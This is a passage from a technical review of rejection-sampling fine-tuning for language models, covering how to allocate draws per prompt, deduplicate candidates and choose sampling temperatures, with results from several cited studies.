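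If each draw is correct with probability p, collecting k correct answers takes k/p draws on average, so a target of 40 requires about 44 draws at p = 90% and 2,000 at p = 2%. A limit on the draws per prompt stops sampling when the model cannot solve a problem or the answer key is wrong.

Tong and colleagues sampled all answers from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a mathematics model, and fine-tuned four other models on about 590,000 examples. The prompts came from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. For comparison, they built a training set of equal size by drawing the same number of answers for every prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

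| Fine-tuned model | Equal draws | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker models gained 4.5 points from Prop2Diff, while the two stronger ones gained only about one. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems and would benefit more from new prompts than from new answers. On GSM8K alone, where equal sampling already finds correct answers to most problems, all four models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower with Prop2Diff than with equal sampling.

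Covering more prompts does not fully explain the gains. When Tong and colleagues made sure that the equal-draw set had at least one correct answer for every prompt, accuracy on MATH hardly improved. On the easier problems in GSM8K, guaranteeing one sampled answer per prompt raised accuracy by about 8 points when the training set was small. Because pass@N counts a prompt as solved after one correct answer, it may underestimate how many draws hard prompts should get.

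Tong and colleagues sampled at T = 1.6 with top-p at 0.95. They had tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.8 and measured how quickly DeepSeekMath-7B-RL found correct answers to the MATH problems. Higher temperatures were faster, but the speeds were similar from T = 1.0 upward, and the output was nonsense at 1.7 and above. T = 1.0 would therefore have found correct answers about as quickly while staying further from the temperatures that produced nonsense. T = 1.6 did give more varied answers in plots of their embeddings, but Tong and colleagues did not choose it by comparing trained models. It also may not suit other models, since Mistral 7B solved no grade-school problems at T = 1.5 without truncation.

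Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million answers, which took roughly 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. Training Mistral-7B on the Prop2Diff data took about 3 days by the same measure. They point out that others can reuse the data, but this helps little if a developer resamples from an updated model in every round.

Much of the sampling went into the hardest prompts and into building a pool larger than either training set needed, with up to 192 correct answers per prompt. A limit of 2,048 draws per prompt would have met the Uniform target for over 90% of prompts with about 5 million draws in total. For Prop2Diff, reaching 90% required a limit of at least 8,000 draws per prompt and over 15 million in total. Tong and colleagues think stopping at 85% or 90% might not hurt accuracy much, though they did not test this.

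### Allocating draws after a pilot sample

GVM-RAFT, the method in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, divides the draws among prompts to reduce noise in training. Each training step follows a gradient, the direction of parameter change that would make the selected answers more likely. The gradient for a prompt is noisy when it is estimated from only a few correct answers.

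Suppose prompt i has success rate p_i and receives n_i draws, and let G_i be the typical size of the gradient from one correct answer. The total noise is then at most

$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i\,n_i}.$$

For a fixed total number of draws, this sum is smallest when n_i is proportional to G_i/√p_i. If the gradients are equally large, a prompt with a 4% success rate gets three times as many draws as one with 36%.

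Without a limit, this rule would waste most of the budget on prompts that the model cannot solve. The paper therefore adds a damping term, which makes the number of draws proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i+\alpha/p_i^{\,\beta-1}}}.$$

With the settings in the experiments, α = 0.001 and β = 2, the weight is largest at a success rate of about 3%. These are the weights for equal gradients:

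| Success rate | 90% | 50% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w with G = 1 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 3.02 | 3.97 | 3.02 | 1.00 |

The success rates and gradients are unknown, so the algorithm first draws a small pilot sample for each prompt to estimate them. It then computes how many candidates to draw for each prompt, draws them, keeps the correct ones and trains for about ten steps. It then repeats the process with the updated model.

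A small pilot misses many hard prompts. With eight pilot draws, a prompt with a 2% success rate yields no correct answer 85% of the time. Its estimated success rate is then zero, so the formula assigns it no further draws. With 32 pilot draws, this still happens about half the time. In the experiments, larger pilots shifted draws toward harder prompts but hardly changed how quickly the model learned.

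The experiments compared GVM-RAFT with an otherwise similar method that gave every prompt the same number of draws. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.6% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with GVM-RAFT and 36.4% with equal draws. The seven-billion-parameter version averaged 49.1% with both methods, so the stronger model gained little, as with DART.

The paper also reports that the smaller model trained about twice as fast with 8 pilot draws and 8 training draws per prompt, and about four times as fast with 32 of each. These speedups are measured in update steps and appear to leave out the pilot draws. Unless developers also train on the pilot answers, the pilot doubles the generation per step, so a twofold speedup would save no generation and a fourfold speedup would halve it.

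The two methods also differ in how much influence they give hard prompts. GVM-RAFT's derivation averages over each prompt's correct answers, so extra draws make a prompt's gradient less noisy without giving the prompt more weight. In DART, every answer counts separately, so a prompt with 192 answers has far more influence on training than a prompt with one.

### One answer per prompt or several

The standard training objective also counts every selected candidate separately. With N = 32, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 29 correct answers on average, and one that it solves 5% of the time contributes 1.6. The easy prompt therefore has 18 times as much weight.

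A cap on the number of answers per prompt reduces this imbalance. A cap of 10 lowers the ratio to about 6 to 1, and a cap of 4 to about 2.5 to 1. Caps can also save computing time, because a developer with an automatic check can stop drawing once a prompt reaches its cap. The easy prompt needs only about 11 draws to produce 10 correct answers. A developer who wants the highest-scoring of N candidates can't stop early.

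In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used a cap of 10 in ReST-EM, an early method that runs several rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They drew 32 candidates for each of 7,500 MATH problems and 64 for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems, all at T = 0.7. In each round, they sampled from the latest model but fine-tuned the original one.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether one large round could replace several smaller ones. With three times as many solutions per problem in a single round, Google's PaLM 2-L model reached 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41% after two normal rounds and 41.9% after three. For the same amount of sampling, resampling from an improved model therefore worked slightly better than increasing N. The difference is small, and results varied enough between runs that accuracy once fell slightly when they doubled the number of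 problems. On programming, a second round made the results worse, which they attribute to overfitting on a small set of problems.

Singh and colleagues also trained on one randomly chosen correct answer for each of about 5,000 problems. The full method, which used several answers per problem, did better on the same problems. It also ran for three rounds instead of one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole gain.

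A cleaner comparison comes from Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, who kept the size of the training set fixed at 31,600 examples. They sampled 1, 4 or 16 answers per question from a teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. At 16 answers per question, the set contains only about 2,000 different questions. They also varied whether they removed duplicate questions, either exact copies or near matches ("fuzzy" deduplication), but they did not remove duplicate answers. For science questions, the average scores on eight mathematics, programming and science benchmarks were as follows:

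| Duplicate questions | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not removed | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Exact copies removed | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Near matches removed | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much, given standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points. Sixteen answers per question did at least as well as one in every row, even though the model saw far fewer questions. The results for programming were similarly close. For mathematics, Guha and colleagues call four answers per question the best setting in one sentence and treat sixteen as the best in another. They settled on sixteen for all three subjects, mainly because it lets them build a much larger training set from the same questions.

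These results support keeping several answers per question, but they are not evidence for stricter selection, because all the sampled answers went into training. In a separate test, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers and compared several ways of selecting half of them. For mathematics questions, training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6, training on answers that a GPT model judged correct gave 40.0, and training on all 63,200 gave 41.9. No filter clearly beat training on everything in any subject, so they left filtering out of their final recipe.

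A strong teacher probably makes fewer mistakes, so a filter has less to remove. Filtering may also have discarded answers to hard questions more often than answers to easy ones. Either effect would make the result a poor guide for a model that trains on its own candidates when most of them are wrong.

### The cost of scoring

Drawing N candidates for each of M prompts takes M × N × (g + s) of compute time, where g is the time to generate one candidate and s is the time to score it. At the speed that Tong and colleagues report for short answers from their seven-billion-parameter model, generating 64,000 candidates would take less than two hours on one A100. Long chains of reasoning would take much longer.

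Comparing a number with an answer key takes almost no compute. A reward model must process each candidate, but this is usually much faster than generating it. A language-model judge that reasons before scoring may generate as much text as the candidate contains, so scoring could take as much compute as generation. Comparing candidates in pairs can take even more. Comparing every pair among N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 judgments, or 28 for 8 candidates and 2,016 for 64. A knockout tournament takes only N − 1, but one mistaken judgment can eliminate the best candidate.

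An expensive scorer can still be the better choice. Suppose a reward model has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and costs almost nothing to run. A judge that costs as much to run on a candidate as the candidate costs to generate would halve the number of candidates the developer can afford, from 64 to 32, and lower c_N from 2.34 to 2.07. Under the normal model, the expected gain in quality is proportional to the correlation times c_N, so the judge gives the larger gain if its correlation is above 0.57.

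A larger N also selects more strongly for the scorer's mistakes. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and the errors are normally distributed, three-quarters of the winner's score advantage is error on average. The winner's true quality still rises with N in that case, but it can level off or fall if the scorer occasionally makes very large errors.

Automatic checks have the same weakness on very hard prompts. Suppose a check passes 1% of wrong answers and the model solves a prompt only once in 2,000 attempts. Drawing 256 candidates instead of 8 raises the chance that at least one passes from about 8% to 93%, but about 95% of the answers that pass are wrong at either count.

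## Duplicate and near-duplicate candidates

A model often repeats an answer when sampled several times on the same prompt, either word for word or as a near-duplicate that differs in wording but not in substance. These repeats use up generation time and scoring calls without adding different answers to choose from. An answer that appears five times in the selected data also has five times as much weight in training as one that appears once.

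Repeated candidates waste draws whether a developer keeps only the best candidate for each prompt or every correct one. Keeping every correct candidate also puts repeated answers in the training data.

Most of the evidence on giving duplicates extra weight concerns exact repeats. According to *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026), which examines version histories as training data for code models, earlier research established that exact repeats waste compute and can make a model worse, but nobody has measured the effect of near-identical versions of a file. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts fine-tuning results from a short trial run, links many duplicates to a small drop in loss and small parameter changes, because the model keeps receiving nearly identical gradients.

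Damage from duplicates may appear only in later training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that repeated training on the same correct mathematics solutions left a model's reasoning fragile when it was then trained on something else. Mixing 6.25% of the original solutions into a gentler version of that later training prevented the damage. The repeats were extra passes over the same texts, but including five copies of a solution in a single pass should have a similar effect to making five passes.

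### The expected number of distinct answers

Suppose the model gives answer i with probability p_i. All N draws miss that answer with probability (1 − p_i)^N, so the expected number of distinct answers is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

If a prompt has five possible answers, one with probability 0.6 and four with probability 0.1 each, eight draws yield about 3.3 distinct answers on average, so nearly five are repeats. With 32 draws, the average rises only to 4.9, and about 27 draws are repeats. The chance that one more draw gives a new answer is 17% after eight draws and 1.4% after 32.

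Now suppose that a higher temperature flattens the probabilities to 0.36 for the common answer and 0.16 for each of the others.

| Answer probabilities | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and four at 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.36 and four at 0.16 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

At the higher temperature, eight draws give about 4.0 distinct answers, which would take 13 draws at the lower temperature. The formula doesn't account for answer quality, so the extra variety helps only if the rarer answers are useful.

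Repeats also reduce the benefit of picking the best candidate. The expected-best factor c_N assumes that candidates' scores are independent. Eight independent normal scores would put the best candidate 1.42 standard deviations above the mean on average. If only the five answers have independent normal scores and each copy gets the same score as its original, that average is at most 0.90 in the first case and 1.03 in the second. Pass@N needs no correction for repeats, because the success rate p already covers all correct answers, common or rare.

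Developers don't know the probabilities, but they can draw n candidates, group the matching ones and count the size n_i of each group. The average number of distinct answers among N of these candidates is

$$\sum_i\left[1-\binom{n-n_i}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}\right].$$

If eight draws give one answer five times and three others once each, four draws would give 2.5 distinct answers on average. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next draw will give a new answer as the share of candidates whose answer appears exactly once, here three in eight. This estimate is very rough for a single prompt, so developers should average it over many prompts.

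### Detecting duplicates

These counts depend on when two answers count as the same. The methods below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

To find exact duplicates, software removes differences in spacing and capitalization, then compares hashes, which are short fingerprints that practically always differ for different texts. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, hashes the prompt and answer together, so identical short answers to two prompts don't count as duplicates. Exact matching takes almost no compute but misses any rewording. Chaudhry removed only exact duplicates from his 7,961 correct candidates, so the rest may include many near-duplicates.

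**N-gram overlap** compares the runs of n consecutive characters or words (n-grams) in two texts. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that appear in either. This catches small edits and moved paragraphs but misses thorough paraphrases. It can also treat answers that differ in one crucial detail as duplicates. For example, a 400-character solution and a copy with one digit changed share about 98% of their three-character sequences, well above *CuratorKIT*'s default threshold of 0.85, even though one may be right and the other wrong.

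MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts without comparing them in full. It applies a series of hash functions to every n-gram in a text and stores the smallest value from each function. The share of stored values that two texts have in common estimates their similarity. With millions of texts, a further indexing step finds likely matches without checking every pair, but one prompt has few enough candidates that developers can compare every pair directly.

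**Edit distance.** The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The standard algorithm takes time proportional to the product of the two lengths, or about four million steps for two answers of 2,000 characters. Like n-gram overlap, edit distance handles paraphrases and changed digits poorly. It is also large when two answers contain the same paragraphs in a different order.

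**Equation lists.** For arithmetic, developers can compare only the calculations. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) extracted the equations from each solution, removed the spaces and joined the equations into one string. They counted solutions with the same string as one reasoning path. This method catches paraphrases that text comparison misses, but it requires clearly marked equations and cannot detect a bad explanation around correct arithmetic.

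It also separates some solutions that most readers would consider the same. Yuan and colleagues give the example of calculating a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Computing the rate per minute and multiplying by 50 counts as a different path from converting 50 minutes to hours and multiplying by 12, which seems sensible. But 12 × 50 / 60 and 12 × (50 / 60) also count as different paths, as do 3 + 4 and 4 + 3. The researchers separated reordered calculations on purpose, to teach the model that the order can change.

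**Syntax trees.** A program's abstract syntax tree represents its structure as nested operations, without layout or comments. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) counted the edits needed to turn one program's tree into another's, then divided by the size of the largest tree for that problem to get a distance between 0 and 1. They chose this measure to separate real differences from superficial ones such as new variable names. It can still exaggerate the difference between two ways of writing the same loop, and it gives a small distance when one changed operator alters the program's behavior.

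**Embeddings.** An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors pointing in similar directions. Comparing embeddings can identify paraphrases in open-ended writing, which has no equations or syntax trees to compare. However, all candidates for one prompt discuss the same subject, so even different solutions can have similar vectors. A similarity threshold that works for deduplicating a whole dataset may therefore merge too many candidates for the same prompt.

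**A language-model judge** can read two solutions and decide whether they use the same approach, which is closest to what developers want to know. It is also the most expensive method, and developers need to check its verdicts against human ones. With 64 candidates and five approaches, comparing each candidate with only one example from each group found so far takes at most 315 comparisons, instead of 2,016 for all pairs. The judge's verdicts may be inconsistent, so the groups can depend on the order of comparison.

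### Where each check belongs

Duplicate prompts should be removed first, because checks within each prompt never compare the candidates for two differently worded versions of the same problem. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training data whose developers removed about 24.2% of the coding prompts as duplicates after comparing n-grams and the problems' sample inputs and outputs. Removing duplicate prompts may have little effect on the trained model. In the OpenThoughts experiments, removing duplicate questions changed most scores only slightly.

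Exact matching should run between sampling and scoring, so that the scorer rates each distinct text once and the software copies the score to its duplicates. In the five-answer example with N = 8, this would cut the scoring calls from 8 to about 3.3 if the repeats match exactly. Developers should store the number of copies of each text, since it may be useful later.

Looser text comparisons should wait until the candidates have been scored, because removing one of two similar answers earlier may remove the correct one. Comparisons of equation lists or syntax trees are also best limited to accepted candidates, since there are fewer of them. The developer can then choose which member of each group to keep. Yuan and colleagues chose the solution whose text had the largest total edit distance from the other selected solutions. With a reward model, the developer can instead keep the highest-scoring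 solution, although score differences between near-duplicates may be mostly noise.

Embeddings are also useful for comparing rounds. *CuratorKIT* stores its embedding index on disk, so a new batch can be compared with earlier ones. Because a judge is expensive, it is most practical on the final selected set, or on a sample of prompts to check whether a cheaper method groups solutions sensibly.

Stopping redundant candidates before they are finished would save more compute. *DeepPrune* (2025) examines this for long reasoning. With 16 attempts per problem, more than 80% of pairs of attempts reached the same final answer on average across several models, and 94.5% did for GLM-4.5-Air. The paper uses embeddings or a language-model judge to try to predict this agreement from the first 700 tokens of each attempt. For training data, though, two different derivations of the same answer may both be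 worth keeping.

Duplicates can also make the validation loss misleadingly low. If developers hold out individual candidates to decide when to stop training, near-duplicates of those candidates may remain in the training set. Fithian and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole problems.

### How many reasoning paths a model finds

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of distinct paths on older LLaMA models. They first fine-tuned the models on human-written solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems, then drew 100 solutions per training question at T = 0.7 and discarded those with wrong answers or faulty calculations. They then trained the original pretrained model on the human solutions plus either one sampled solution per path or all the correct sampled solutions. The last three columns show test accuracy.

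| Model | Correct solutions per question | Distinct paths per question | Human solutions only | Plus distinct paths | Plus all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 53.3 | 5.25 | 35.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 60.8 | 5.19 | 41.6% | 47.5% | 46.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.5 | 5.26 | 43.0% | 49.1% | 46.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 71.6 | 5.29 | 50.0% | 54.8% | 53.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.6% | 54.5% | not tested |

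For the four smaller models, Yuan and colleagues had about 47,000 examples when they kept only distinct paths, compared with 400,000 when they kept everything. Training on only the distinct paths gave better results for three of the four models and took far less training. They conclude that the number of distinct paths predicts the benefit better than the number of examples does.

The LLaMA-7B results complicate that conclusion. The model did best with the repeats included. With an eighth of the full set, about 50,000 examples, it reached 41.1%, close to the 41.7% from a similar number of distinct solutions. For this model, removing duplicates may have saved training time without improving the data.

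The number of distinct paths grew slowly but did not level off. For LLaMA-7B it was 2.20 with 12 draws, 2.93 with 25, 3.94 with 50 and 5.25 with 100, so each doubling added about a third. The five-answer example levels off because it has only five answers, while real problems have many rare ones, though some are trivial variations such as reordered sums. Accuracy rose only from 41.6% with 12 draws to 41.7% with 100.

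LLaMA-33B gave the most correct solutions and the fewest distinct paths. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to memorization, since they had fine-tuned the model on the same questions they used for sampling. Sampling at T = 1.0 reduced correct solutions per question from 88.7 to 82.4 but increased distinct paths from 2.78 to 4.77. Yuan and colleagues did not train on the T = 1.0 samples, so it is unknown whether the extra paths would have improved the model.

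Combining 400 draws from the four smaller models gave 12.84 distinct paths per question and raised LLaMA-7B to 49.3% and LLaMA-33B to 56.5%. Some of this variety comes from drawing more samples. If LLaMA-7B's count kept growing by a third with each doubling, 400 draws from it alone would give about nine distinct paths.

### How much variety a higher temperature adds

Below a certain temperature, extra draws are almost useless. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied preference optimization, which trains a model on better and worse answers to the same prompt. They found that below some temperature, the answers sampled for a prompt were largely identical and could no longer form useful pairs. The threshold differed between models, at about 0.9 for Gemma 2 2B and about 1.0 for Mistral 7B, both instruction-tuned.

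These values are only approximate. In other experiments with the same Mistral model, Jin and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and settled on T = 0.8. Duplicates do less harm in rejection-sampling fine-tuning than in preference pairs, because fine-tuning can still use one copy of a repeated answer. But a developer who draws 16 nearly identical candidates uses the compute for all 16 and has only about one distinct answer to choose from. Counting distinct answers on a few hundred prompts at several temperatures would show at which temperatures this happens for a particular model and task.

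Above the threshold, a higher temperature adds variety, but a model can keep producing the same few program structures. Fithian and colleagues compared raising the temperature with DRY-SFT as ways to get more varied programs from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. DRY-SFT prompts the model for five different solutions in sequence, showing it the earlier ones each time, then trains it on each solution without the earlier ones in the prompt. They tested both methods on HumanEval+, a set of Python problems with extended tests. Structural distance is the average syntax-tree distance between passing programs for the same problem.

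| Model and temperature | Pass@100 | Structural distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, T = 0.8 | 85.1% | 0.072 |
| Original model, T = 2.6 | 91.0% | 0.175 |
| After DRY-SFT, T = 0.8 | 96.0% | 0.264 |

Pass@100 for the original model peaked at T = 2.6 and dropped steeply near 3.0. The original model did not reach the DRY-SFT model's structural distance at any temperature. Fithian and colleagues conclude that temperature recovers some coverage but not structural variety. A milder conclusion seems to fit their figures better, since T = 2.6 closed about 54% of the gap on both measures. The pass@100 confidence intervals of the original model at T = 2.6 and the DRY-SFT model also overlap. A temperature this high would be unusable for many other models, such as DeepSeekMath-7B-RL.

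Reinforcement learning can make a model much more repetitive even when the temperature stays the same. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Vector Policy Optimization*, using Qwen3-1.7B on MuSiQue, where each question requires facts from two to four paragraphs. They gave every answer five scores, four for citing the right paragraphs and one for the answer itself, and counted two candidates as distinct if any score differed. They drew 30 candidates per question at T = 0.7 from each of three models: the original, one trained with GRPO (a common reinforcement-learning algorithm), and one trained with their own method, VPO, which rewards sets of answers with different strengths.

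| | Original | GRPO | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct candidates per 30 | 4.04 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Groups of three with more than one distinct candidate | 45.4% | 10.8% | 85.3% |
| Distinct candidates with at least half the maximum score | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.44 |
| Average best score among 30 | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.832 |

The share of groups with more than one distinct candidate fell from 45.4% to 10.8% under GRPO. The sampling settings were identical, so training caused the drop. The VPO model's share was 85.3%, but this is not directly comparable with the figures for independent draws because the model generates its three answers in one response, with the earlier ones in context.

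Counting by scores also overstates repetition in a good model. Two differently worded answers with full marks on all five scores count as the same, so a perfect model would have only one distinct candidate per question. However, the GRPO model was far from perfect, and VPO could still find better answers.

A higher temperature helped the GRPO model only slightly. In separate training runs on MuSiQue, raising T from 0.7 to 1.5 increased its average best-of-30 score from 0.767 to 0.788, while the VPO model scored 0.847 at T = 0.7. On EUREQA, a set of questions about chains of related people, places and works, the same increase narrowed the gap between the two methods from 0.034 to 0.014. Developers who sample from a model after reinforcement learning should therefore recheck the number of distinct answers, even if the temperature worked well before.

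### Reasons to keep some repeats

Answers that a model gives often can be more likely to be correct. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA-7B trained only on human solutions answered 35.9% of the test questions correctly with greedy decoding. Taking the most common final answer among 100 samples raised this to 48.7%, and the same method raised LLaMA-33B's accuracy from 54.6% to 72.6%. When there is no answer key, deleting repeats before counting them would lose this evidence. Frequency is still weak evidence on problems where the model consistently makes the same mistake.

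Removing repeats can also increase the share of wrong answers in the selected set. Suppose a scorer accepts eight candidates for a prompt. Five are copies of one correct solution, and the other three are all distinct, two of them wrong. Removing the repeats leaves four candidates and raises the share of wrong answers from 25% to 50%. The correct solution loses weight because the model generated it often, so unusual wrong answers that the scorer accepted make up more of the set.

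Requiring novelty during sampling has a similar drawback. When Fithian and colleagues had the model write 20 solutions in sequence, each different from the earlier ones, the pass rate fell from 78.7% for the first to 61.6% for the last, though it fluctuated considerably in between. In the experiments by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, the original model had the most distinct candidates but the lowest best score, because many of its answers scored zero on everything.

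Keeping duplicates also has a statistical justification. Classical rejection sampling keeps accepted draws in proportion to how often they occur, so the selected set follows the model's own distribution over correct answers. Removing duplicates gives common and rare solutions equal weight. In the five-answer example, if all eight candidates are correct, the common answer's share of the training weight falls from 60% to about 30%. This pushes the model toward solutions it would rarely write, which helps if they are good alternatives but does harm if they are just awkward.

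Limiting the number of copies is a compromise between keeping all duplicates and removing them. If one solution appears five times and three others appear once each, the common solution gets 62.5% of the weight when every copy is kept, 40% with a limit of two copies, and 25% when all duplicates are removed. Stricter removal is safer when a reliable check has confirmed every answer. With a noisy scorer, developers have more reason to keep some repeats, or at least to look closely at accepted answers that appear only once.

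## What candidate temperature and diversity do to the trained model

A higher temperature and fewer duplicates can improve a pool of candidates, but this does not always improve the trained model, which also has to be able to learn from the answers that developers select. Testing the effect on the model requires training a separate model on each set of candidates, so there are far fewer results than for pass@N.

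### How a selected answer changes the model

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in a selected answer, and the gradient is largest for the unlikely ones. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p. This is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1. Training on an answer that the model was already almost certain to write therefore changes the model very little, however high the answer scores.

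A higher temperature puts more unlikely tokens into the candidates. Some of these tokens begin a better approach, while others add odd wording or a detour that happens not to change the final answer. A check on the final answer accepts both kinds, and training then makes both more likely.

Suppose a model trains on a very large number of its own answers, all sampled at temperature T and none discarded. The best fit to those answers is the distribution they came from, so the model learns to write at T = 1 the way it used to write at T. In the earlier three-token example, the error token C has a probability of 9.0% at T = 1. Training on samples from T = 1 would leave this unchanged, while samples from T = 0.5 would lower it to 1.6% and samples from T = 1.5 would raise it to 14.8%. When developers train on high-temperature candidates, selection has to remove enough bad answers to outweigh this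 increase.

### Two temperatures and two teachers

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, compared temperatures by training a student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on answers from a teacher, either gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. They sampled the teacher's answers to mathematics problems at T = 0.6 and T = 1.0 and trained the student on a random sample of them, without picking the best per prompt. The table gives the student's average accuracy, in percent, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

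| Teacher | Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 50,000 at T = 0.6 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| | 50,000 at T = 1.0 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| | 100,000 at T = 1.0 | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| | 50,000 at T = 0.6, then 50,000 at T = 1.0 | 85.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 25,000 at T = 0.6 | 79.0 | 71.3 |
| | 25,000 at T = 1.0 | 82.9 | 70.2 |
| | 25,000 at T = 0.6, then 25,000 at T = 1.0 | 83.1 | 73.1 |

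With gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, T = 1.0 was better on both tests. With Qwen3-Next-80B, it was 3.9 points better on the 2024 problems but 1.1 points worse on the 2025 problems.

Each test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The 4.2-point gain on AIME 2025 with the first teacher is slightly more than one problem, and the 1.1-point loss with the second is a third of a problem. Yan and colleagues averaged over 64 answers per problem, which makes each model's score fairly precise. But two training runs on similar data can differ by a problem or so by chance, and the table gives only one figure per setting, without a range across runs. The results mildly favor T = 1.0 and don't establish that the second teacher needs a lower temperature.

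Yan and colleagues also measured how likely each answer was under its teacher, using the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 shifted these values much less for Qwen3-Next-80B than for gpt-oss-120b. A student of Qwen3-Next-80B therefore had less added variety to learn from, which could explain the mixed result. Developers who change teachers should compare how much each teacher's answers vary at the chosen temperature.

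The student's training loss stayed higher on the T = 1.0 answers. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that these answers were harder to learn, but even a perfect student would have a higher loss on them, because more varied text is harder to predict. In the three-token example, a student that matched the distribution exactly would have an average loss of 0.44 per token at T = 0.5 and 0.83 at T = 1. Training loss is therefore a poor guide for choosing a temperature, and in the gpt-oss-120b experiment the student with the higher loss scored better.

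### Low temperature first, then high

The best results in the table come from training on T = 0.6 answers first and T = 1.0 answers afterward. Yan and colleagues reason that consistent answers give the student a stable start, so it can then learn from more varied ones. With gpt-oss-120b, this schedule scored 81.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 78.9% for the same number of answers all sampled at T = 1.0, a difference of about 0.7 of a problem.

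A repeat of the comparison used 90,000 answers covering mathematics, programming and science. The schedule was ahead on AIME 2025 (77.5% against 75.8%) and on graduate-level science questions (66.4% against 65.4%), and slightly behind on programming (51.0% against 51.3%). Small gains on several tests are more convincing than a gain on one, but they do not show whether the order matters. The comparisons include neither the reverse order nor a run with the two sets shuffled together, which would give the student the same mix of answers. The recipe for the final model also resets the learning rate to its starting value for the second stage, which may help by itself. With Qwen3-Next-80B, the schedule used twice as many answers as either single-temperature run, so the extra data may account for its lead.

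The final model was trained on 105,000 answers from T = 0.6 and 330,000 from T = 1.0. Its AIME 2025 score was 47.4% before training, 74.0% after the low-temperature stage and 83.0% after the high-temperature stage. The second stage had about three times as much data, so the effect of temperature can't be separated from the effect of quantity.

A schedule like this is simple with a teacher, because the teacher stays the same and developers can sample both sets in advance. A model that samples from itself changes after the first stage, so methods for repeated self-training such as B-STaR adjust the temperature as it changes.

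Yan and colleagues also tried to pick the teacher answers that would help the student most. They preferred answers with many sentences that were much more probable under the teacher than under the student. With 50,000 answers from gpt-oss-120b at T = 1.0, this raised the AIME 2025 score from 76.1% to 79.2%, about as much as doubling the number of random answers. With Qwen3-Next-80B, the gain on the same test was only 0.6 points. The method needs a separate teacher because a model that samples from itself assigns the same probabilities in both roles.

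### Prompting for different approaches

Temperature acts on one token at a time, so it often changes an answer's wording but not its plan. DRY-SFT addressed this by asking for several different solutions in sequence. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) have the model choose an approach before it writes each answer. They compare the trained models with ones trained on high-temperature samples.

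In Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, the model lists several approaches to a problem and estimates a probability for each. In GROOT, another prompting method, the model builds a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm and then which data structure to use, and picks different paths through it. Any two paths differ in at least one decision that the model marked as important.

Both methods then put each approach in a separate prompt as a hidden instruction and tell the model to reason as if it had thought of the approach itself. Software discards answers that mention the instruction. The training data pair the remaining answers with the original problem, so the trained model needs no special prompt.

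Gurung and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,833 programming problems from the Cobalt collection, each of which the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four ordinary candidates per problem, the model solved 42 problems at the default temperature of 0.85 and 64 at T = 1.5. At T = 2.5 the text degraded and the model solved 34. With four candidates per problem from GROOT, it solved 155.

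They estimate that ordinary sampling at T = 1.5 would need about 26 candidates per problem to match that. They got this figure by scaling down in proportion from the 379 problems solved with 64 candidates. The true number is probably lower, because returns diminish as N grows. A power law fitted to the results for 4 and 64 candidates gives about 16.

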